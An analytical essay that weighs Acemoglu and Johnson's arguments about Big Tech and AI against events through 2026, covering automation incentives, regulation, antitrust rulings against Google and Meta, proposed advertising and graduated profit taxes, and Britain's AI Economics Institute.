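Chatbots now link to their sources, so the op-ed's complaint about missing footnotes is out of date. The worry behind it, that people would accept one confident answer, is harder to settle. Links help only if people follow them, and models still often answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and records how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right and declined the rest. A chatbot that looks up the facts first may do better, but a user who sees only the answer still can't tell whether it was a guess.

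### Building machines to replace people

Acemoglu and Johnson's claim about machine intelligence is partly about what companies aim for and partly about what happens to workers.

The leading companies clearly want models that can do a job unaided, and the tests they compete on reward that ability. One coding test in Artificial Analysis' index consists of 132 changes to real software projects, and a model scores only if the person in charge of the project would accept its work. In a test of scientific research, a model must pass every check on a task to get any credit. The index measures what a model finishes, not whether it makes a human programmer or scientist better at the job.

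Kan and colleagues chose the fields for their test by asking where the most advanced AI would matter most. They left out government and real estate, and they note that many tasks are already not worth the price of Anthropic's best model. This fits Johnson's commercial notion of a vision. The evidence bears out the claim that the leading companies pursue machine intelligence, and the claim now applies to Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google.

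A customer can use the same AI model to replace workers or to make them more productive, so a high score on a coding test doesn't show which will happen. Suppose a programmer used to write one change a day and now reviews five a day written by an AI system. A company with plenty of software left to build gets more value from each programmer, but one with a fixed amount of work can dismiss four out of five. To learn which is happening, researchers would need to track jobs and wages at companies that adopted AI and at similar companies that didn't. It remains undecided whether employers mainly use AI to cut staff, as Johnson worries.

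There is also some evidence against the idea that executives' personal beliefs determine what they build. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe the risks quite differently. In October 2026 Altman said that AI's benefits justified accepting "bad things" such as hacks and scams, while Amodei had called for companies to slow down. In *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, Blakeley (2026) dismisses the contrast, arguing that both men gain from talking up the technology's power because it distracts people from the power of the companies.

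Altman and Amodei sell similar products to similar customers, and their models appear next to each other in the same ranking. If different convictions lead to such similar products, competition and the desire for profit probably explain more than vision does. A defender of Johnson could answer that the two men disagree only about speed and danger, and share the belief that matters, that AI should do whatever people can do. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the shared vision very hard to distinguish from what the market rewards.

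Amodei's beliefs did affect the timing of Anthropic's next model. On November 30, 2026, he announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training it by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend). A less worried chief executive might not have waited. This is the clearest recent evidence that it matters who the chief executive is, but it concerns when to build a model rather than what kind to build.

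### Rival centres of power

The op-ed's last claim was that countervailing power had faded. Acemoglu and Johnson joked that the US government could no longer regulate "anything larger than a kitten". Barthold disagreed in 2023, accusing them of overlooking the "many competing power centers" that technology companies face. Events since then offer some support for both views.

Competition authorities have mostly studied the industry without intervening. The FTC's staff listed areas to watch. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Amazon's and Google's ties with Anthropic and Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection, then closed all three cases. Congress had passed no law on the most advanced AI models by early December 2026.

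In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned only on July 1. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the government's new arrangements as a licensing system in practice. The episode shows that the government is strong enough to take a leading company's best products off the market. But it did so by executive action, without a statute passed for the purpose, and officials who can act this freely could also be lenient with companies they like. Acemoglu and Johnson wanted governments to answer to organised citizens, and the episode is weaker evidence of citizens' power than of the state's.

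Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections that November, and MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call the backlash against data centres a crucial element in those victories. People vote for many reasons, so the result doesn't measure opinion on AI alone. It doesn't guarantee a change of policy either. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* asks whether Democrats will challenge the industry or just offer a more palatable version of its plans. Still, the outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology leaders have captivated the public. ABC News reported that Elon Musk regretted spending nearly $500 million on the elections.

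Investors also acted as a check, which Acemoglu and Johnson hadn't expected. A crash in early November wiped out about $3 trillion of market value. Some commentators blamed the election, but MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI shares were already falling because investors doubted that revenue would ever match the spending. The research firm Gartner had estimated in October that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus expect slower construction to push developers towards useful applications, which would move the industry in roughly the direction Johnson wants without anyone adopting his policies.

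A crash could also leave the industry with fewer companies. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the situation to the railways and warns that the dominant firms could absorb failing rivals unless regulators act first. Companies with profitable older businesses, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, would be well placed to buy them.

Barthold was right that the companies face powerful opponents, and the op-ed's description of a government unable to act is out of date. It is still unclear whether those opponents can change what the companies build, as well as where they build it and when they release it. Amodei chose to delay his next model, though no American law would have stopped him from starting on time.

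## The remedies: antitrust, taxes and data rights

In several places, Johnson and Acemoglu have proposed breaking up Big Tech, taxing it in new ways and giving people rights over their data. They don't expect break-ups alone to change what companies build.

They called for break-ups most plainly in a column that the Taipei Times (2023) published in March, two months before their book came out. They wrote that the largest platforms "should be broken up" so that recommendation algorithms would face more competition. They also wanted people to be able to move their social network to another platform, much as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. A tax on digital advertising came second on their list, but they called it more important.

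In the book, break-ups are a secondary remedy. Chicago Booth Review's *If Big Tech Is a Problem, What's the Solution?* quotes Acemoglu and Johnson's view that break-ups would "create room for greater diversity of innovations" but do little to change how the companies make money. They describe antitrust as "a complementary tool" to the larger aim of redirecting technology. According to MIT Sloan, they also recommend tax reform that rewards employment over automation, public support for varied research, and repeal of Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

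In their June 2023 op-ed, Acemoglu and Johnson asked Congress for ownership rights over the data behind AI systems, privacy rules that limit surveillance, and a graduated corporate tax, whose rate rises with a company's profit in dollars. They didn't ask for antitrust suits, but they expected the tax to make shareholders press the tech giants "to break themselves up". In *Rebalancing AI* (December 2023), an article for the IMF's magazine, they wrote of "even requiring more competition" but didn't explain how.

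Johnson discussed break-ups on his own in April 2025, in a BBC Mundo interview that La Nación republished. He thought separating WhatsApp from Facebook would be fairly easy and wouldn't harm the product. He cited Standard Oil as a precedent, which became 34 companies after the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. He said most of them did well and the shareholders gained. But he wondered whether a split would be enough without a move away from advertising.

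In a talk on AI and antitrust, Acemoglu said he worries less about high prices than about the direction of innovation, and doubts that two or three dominant companies will produce real alternatives. He therefore supports antitrust action, including possible break-ups, but considers it "a very blunt tool" and not the main one.

### Paying for data

Acemoglu and Johnson want AI companies to pay for the data they use. They left open who would collect the payment and how to set the price.

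The payment per person could be tiny. Suppose an AI company with $20 billion of revenue had to pay 5% of it, or $1 billion, to a billion people whose writing and pictures it had used. Each would get one dollar. Few people would negotiate over a dollar, so data rights would matter mainly if some organisation could bargain for many people together. Acemoglu and Johnson's op-ed suggests a collective approach, since they ask for help with "problems that communities define" and for tools that make workers more productive, rather than for individual cheques.

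### A tax that rewards splitting up

The op-ed gives no rates for the graduated tax, but suppose, using invented rates, that the government takes 20% of a company's first $10 billion of profit and 40% of anything above that. A company with $100 billion of profit would pay $2 billion on the first $10 billion and $36 billion on the rest, or $38 billion in total. If it split into two equal companies, they would pay $18 billion each, or $36 billion in total. If it split into ten equal companies, they would pay $20 billion in total, because all their profit would be taxed at 20%.

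Every additional company gets its own lower band. As long as each one still earns more than the threshold, a further split saves the difference between the two rates multiplied by the threshold, which here is 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion. The threshold therefore makes a large difference to how hard the tax pushes:

| Profit taxed at the lower rate | Total tax as one company | As two | As ten |
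|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $39.8 billion | $39.6 billion | $38 billion |
| First $10 billion | $38 billion | $36 billion | $20 billion |
| First $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Hardly any shareholder would bother to demand a split if the threshold were $1 billion. If it were $50 billion, splitting the company in two would save $10 billion in tax, but there would be no tax reason to split it further.

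Splitting also has costs, because the two companies may each need their own data centres and research staff. In the $10 billion case, shareholders keep $62 billion if the company stays whole and $64 billion if it splits without losing any profit. If the split cuts combined profit by more than about $3.3 billion, shareholders are better off keeping the company whole.

Even a strong incentive might not influence the people who decide. Outside shareholders have little say at Anthropic. According to its stock market filing, the founders' company holds just over half the votes on most matters, and a trust generally chooses most of the board. A company that spends everything it earns on computing has no profit to tax, however large it is. And a conglomerate could sell its video or phone business and keep its AI laboratory, which would make it smaller without adding a competitor in AI.

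When Acemoglu and Johnson proposed their advertising tax in 2024, they chose to tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can easily hide profits in low-tax countries. Companies could avoid a graduated tax on profits in the same way.

### The tax on digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson's most detailed proposal is the advertising tax. *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* recommends a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, starting with revenue earned in the United States. Subscription income would be exempt.

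They argue that a platform that sells advertising needs to hold people's attention, and that outrage, envy and fear hold it well. The longer people stay, the more data the platform collects, and the better it can target advertisements. In 2024 Johnson told Le Moel that digital advertising was "like tobacco and junk food". He wanted to tax it heavily rather than ban it. Cigarette taxes were one of several reasons that smoking among American adults fell from about 45% at its peak, probably in the 1960s, to just over 11% now.

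A 50% tax on revenue costs a company far more than a 50% tax on profit. A company that spends $60 to earn $100 in advertising revenue above the threshold would make $40 before the tax and lose $10 after it, unless it could charge advertisers more. Acemoglu and Johnson intend this effect because they want to make the advertising business model unattractive. When they wrote, advertising brought in over 95% of Meta's revenue.

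However, the tax would apply to advertising whether or not the service carrying it did harm. A plumber's advertisement beside a search result would be taxed the same as one in a feed full of quarrels. Many people would also lose a free service. When BBC Mundo's interviewer raised this, Johnson accepted the point and suggested lower subscription prices for students, older people and poorer countries.

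Johnson told Le Moel that the tax would raise about $200 billion a year for the United States. At a 50% rate, raising that much would require $400 billion of revenue above the threshold. The American digital advertising market appears to be smaller than that. *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age*, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, puts one group of large companies' American advertising sales at about $250 billion in 2025, or 56% of all advertising in the country. That implies a total of roughly $446 billion. Traditional media take about a quarter, which leaves around $335 billion for digital. A 50% tax on that would raise about $167 billion, before accounting for each company's $500 million exemption and any changes in behaviour to avoid the tax. Johnson's figure would be more plausible if it included revenue from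 other countries, since worldwide digital advertising was on course to reach about $600 billion in 2024. In either case, the tax would raise less if it succeeded in moving companies away from digital advertising.

Acemoglu and Johnson's advertising tax would do little to break companies up. A company that split in two would gain a second exemption, worth $250 million. For a business with $100 billion of advertising revenue, that is about half a percent of the tax bill. The economist Paul Romer, whose earlier proposal resembles theirs, was more concerned with size. According to The Statesman's *Taxing gatekeepers~II*, his rates start at 5% on revenue between $5 billion and $10 billion and reach 72.5% above $60 billion, so a very large company could save a lot by splitting up. Acemoglu and Johnson chose a low threshold because they think smaller platforms can do the same damage.

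Some leading AI developers don't depend on advertising, which limits what the tax can do. Anthropic sells access to its models, which is close to what the tax is supposed to encourage, but it still pursues machine intelligence. The tax might stop chatbots from coming to rely on advertising, and it would weaken Alphabet and Meta, which pay for their AI research partly with advertising money. But it wouldn't give anyone a direct reason to build tools that help workers.

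### What happened in court

American antitrust enforcers have taken Google to court twice and Meta once. They won both cases against Google but haven't obtained a break-up in any of the three.

In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In 2025 Mehta declined to ban the payments. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) gives two of his reasons: a ban would hurt the companies receiving the money, and competition from AI was making Google's position less secure. Mehta also let Google keep its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

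Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Search Monopoly Verdict* report (2026). The states suing alongside the federal government want Google banned from paying to be the default. Otherwise, they argue, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. This closely resembles the feedback loop that Acemoglu and Johnson describe. The Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9, 2026.

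The second Google case concerned the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use one of its tools to reach its advertising exchange. On September 2, 2026 she ordered changes to the system but refused to make Google sell any of it. She called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law, then let it keep*. The Justice Department praised the order but left open whether it would appeal, and Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* mentions an appeal by Google.

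The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the agency hadn't shown that the company still held a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government against Google, thinks the remedies fall far short of the offences. Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) complains instead that enforcers were trying to punish a company for building the best product. That is hard to accept for advertising tools, because Brinkema found that publishers used Google's tool to get access to the exchange, not because they thought it was better.

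These cases suggest that antitrust will be a slow and uncertain way to change AI. The search suit began in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and is still under appeal. By the time a court chose the remedy, AI had become a reason to be lenient with Google, itself a leading AI developer. Enforcers also have to prove illegal conduct in a particular market. Several companies now compete to build the best model, so a monopoly over models would be difficult to show, and it is legal for their executives to share an outlook. Even a complete victory in the advertising case would not have changed Google's AI laboratory.

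### Would smaller companies build anything different?

Barthold, reviewing the book for Reason, calls its treatment of current antitrust disputes a caricature. He thinks Acemoglu and Johnson don't much care whether Google has the best search engine or Facebook is really a monopoly. He also says they mock American antitrust law for looking only at prices, then later admit that it also covers quality and innovation. Two judges have since found that Google broke the law, but the judge in the Meta case shared Barthold's doubt that Facebook is a monopoly.

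Other critics accept that the platforms have too much power but doubt that break-ups would reduce it. Fiona Scott Morton, a former Justice Department official, pointed out that Facebook without Instagram would still have the middle-aged users whose friends are all there. She would rather make networks exchange posts, so that nobody has to join Facebook to reach people on it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly warns in Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* that a "baby Facebook" might grow to the size of the original within a few years. Acemoglu and Johnson's demand that users be able to move their networks partly addresses both objections.

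Acemoglu and Johnson have no such answer to the objection that smaller companies might automate just as much. They largely concede the point for social media, writing in 2024 that breaking up Meta would leave similar harm if the new companies kept the same business model. The same reasoning applies to AI. If customers will pay most for software that replaces staff, ten developers will have as much reason to build it as three. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that at least one company is more likely to try something else if there are ten, but that company would still have to find buyers.

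*Rebalancing AI* proposes taxing labour and software equally, which deals with this better because it applies to companies of every size. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and software that does the same job costs $55,000. If taxes add 25% to the worker's cost and 5% to the software's, the employer pays $62,500 for the worker or $57,750 for the software, and so chooses the software, even though it costs more before tax. With equal rates, the worker keeps the job. Equal rates no longer save the job once the software becomes much cheaper than the worker, which may happen with AI.

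### Who would do the steering?

Marcus Shera, in a review for the Independent Institute, expects lobbyists to capture any government programme for steering technology. If officials reward inventions that help workers, the rewards will go to whoever can most cheaply persuade them that an invention qualifies. He also doubts that anyone can choose technologies individually. Computers, for example, made clerks and scientists more productive for decades, and then led to the AI that Acemoglu and Johnson fear will replace them.

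In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, Acemoglu and Johnson agree that government "cannot be the nerve center of innovation". They want it to set incentives and leave the inventing to companies, as they say it did with energy. This answers Shera's second point better than his first. A flat tax leaves officials little to decide, but in *Rebalancing AI* Acemoglu and Johnson also want government to fund research that complements workers and to advise schools and hospitals on which products actually do this. Officials would have to make those judgements, and the companies with the most to gain would lobby them hard. Johnson has spent years describing how Wall Street won over its regulators, so he can hardly dismiss the risk.

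In early 2024, Chakravorti warned in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* that new AI regulation might increase the leading companies' market power. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends half. The $500 million exemption in Acemoglu and Johnson's advertising tax is partly meant to spare newcomers. They offered no similar exemption for data rights, and having to pay for training data could be a serious burden for a small developer.

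### The AI Economics Institute

Few of these ideas have made headway in Washington. Johnson told BBC Mundo in 2025 that the Trump administration wasn't taking them up. He had said in Times Higher Education's *Nobel economist Simon Johnson* (2024) that economists should have a plan ready for when politicians change their minds. Since June 2026 he has chaired Britain's new AI Economics Institute, a joint body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute resembles a proposal in *Rebalancing AI* for a group of AI experts inside government whom other departments could consult.

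The institute gathers evidence and builds economic models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as "not a policy-setting body", so Johnson can't use it to tax or break up companies. But its research questions overlap with his. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), lists how AI affects market concentration, the entry of new firms and the division of income between workers and owners, as well as "the conditions for pro-worker AI".

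More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. The institute also hopes to use tax and statistical records and to link public data with private. Such records could help settle whether employers mainly use AI to replace people. The institute is less well placed to find out who chose the technology's direction, because Britain imports most of its AI and the important decisions are made abroad.

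Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement with the government promising "close collaboration" and insights into how people use their products. The op-ed called two of these companies "Big AI". The government also promised a working group with all four to speed up the institute's research.

The institute has good reason to want the developers' help, since only they can see in detail what people do with their models. But relying on them gives the companies some influence over what the institute can study. The joint statement contains no terms on who selects the data, whether the companies may see findings before publication, or whether outside researchers can check them. The government's priorities will also shape the research. It wants Britain to embrace AI and has promised to publish only "selected analysis".

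However, the institute can draw on official records that the companies don't control, and it plans to work with trade unions and universities. Johnson has also long criticised the industry, and told Times Higher Education that "Big tech doesn't like us". It will be easier to judge how far the arrangement constrains him once the institute publishes work on concentration in AI, where its findings could be unwelcome to all four companies.
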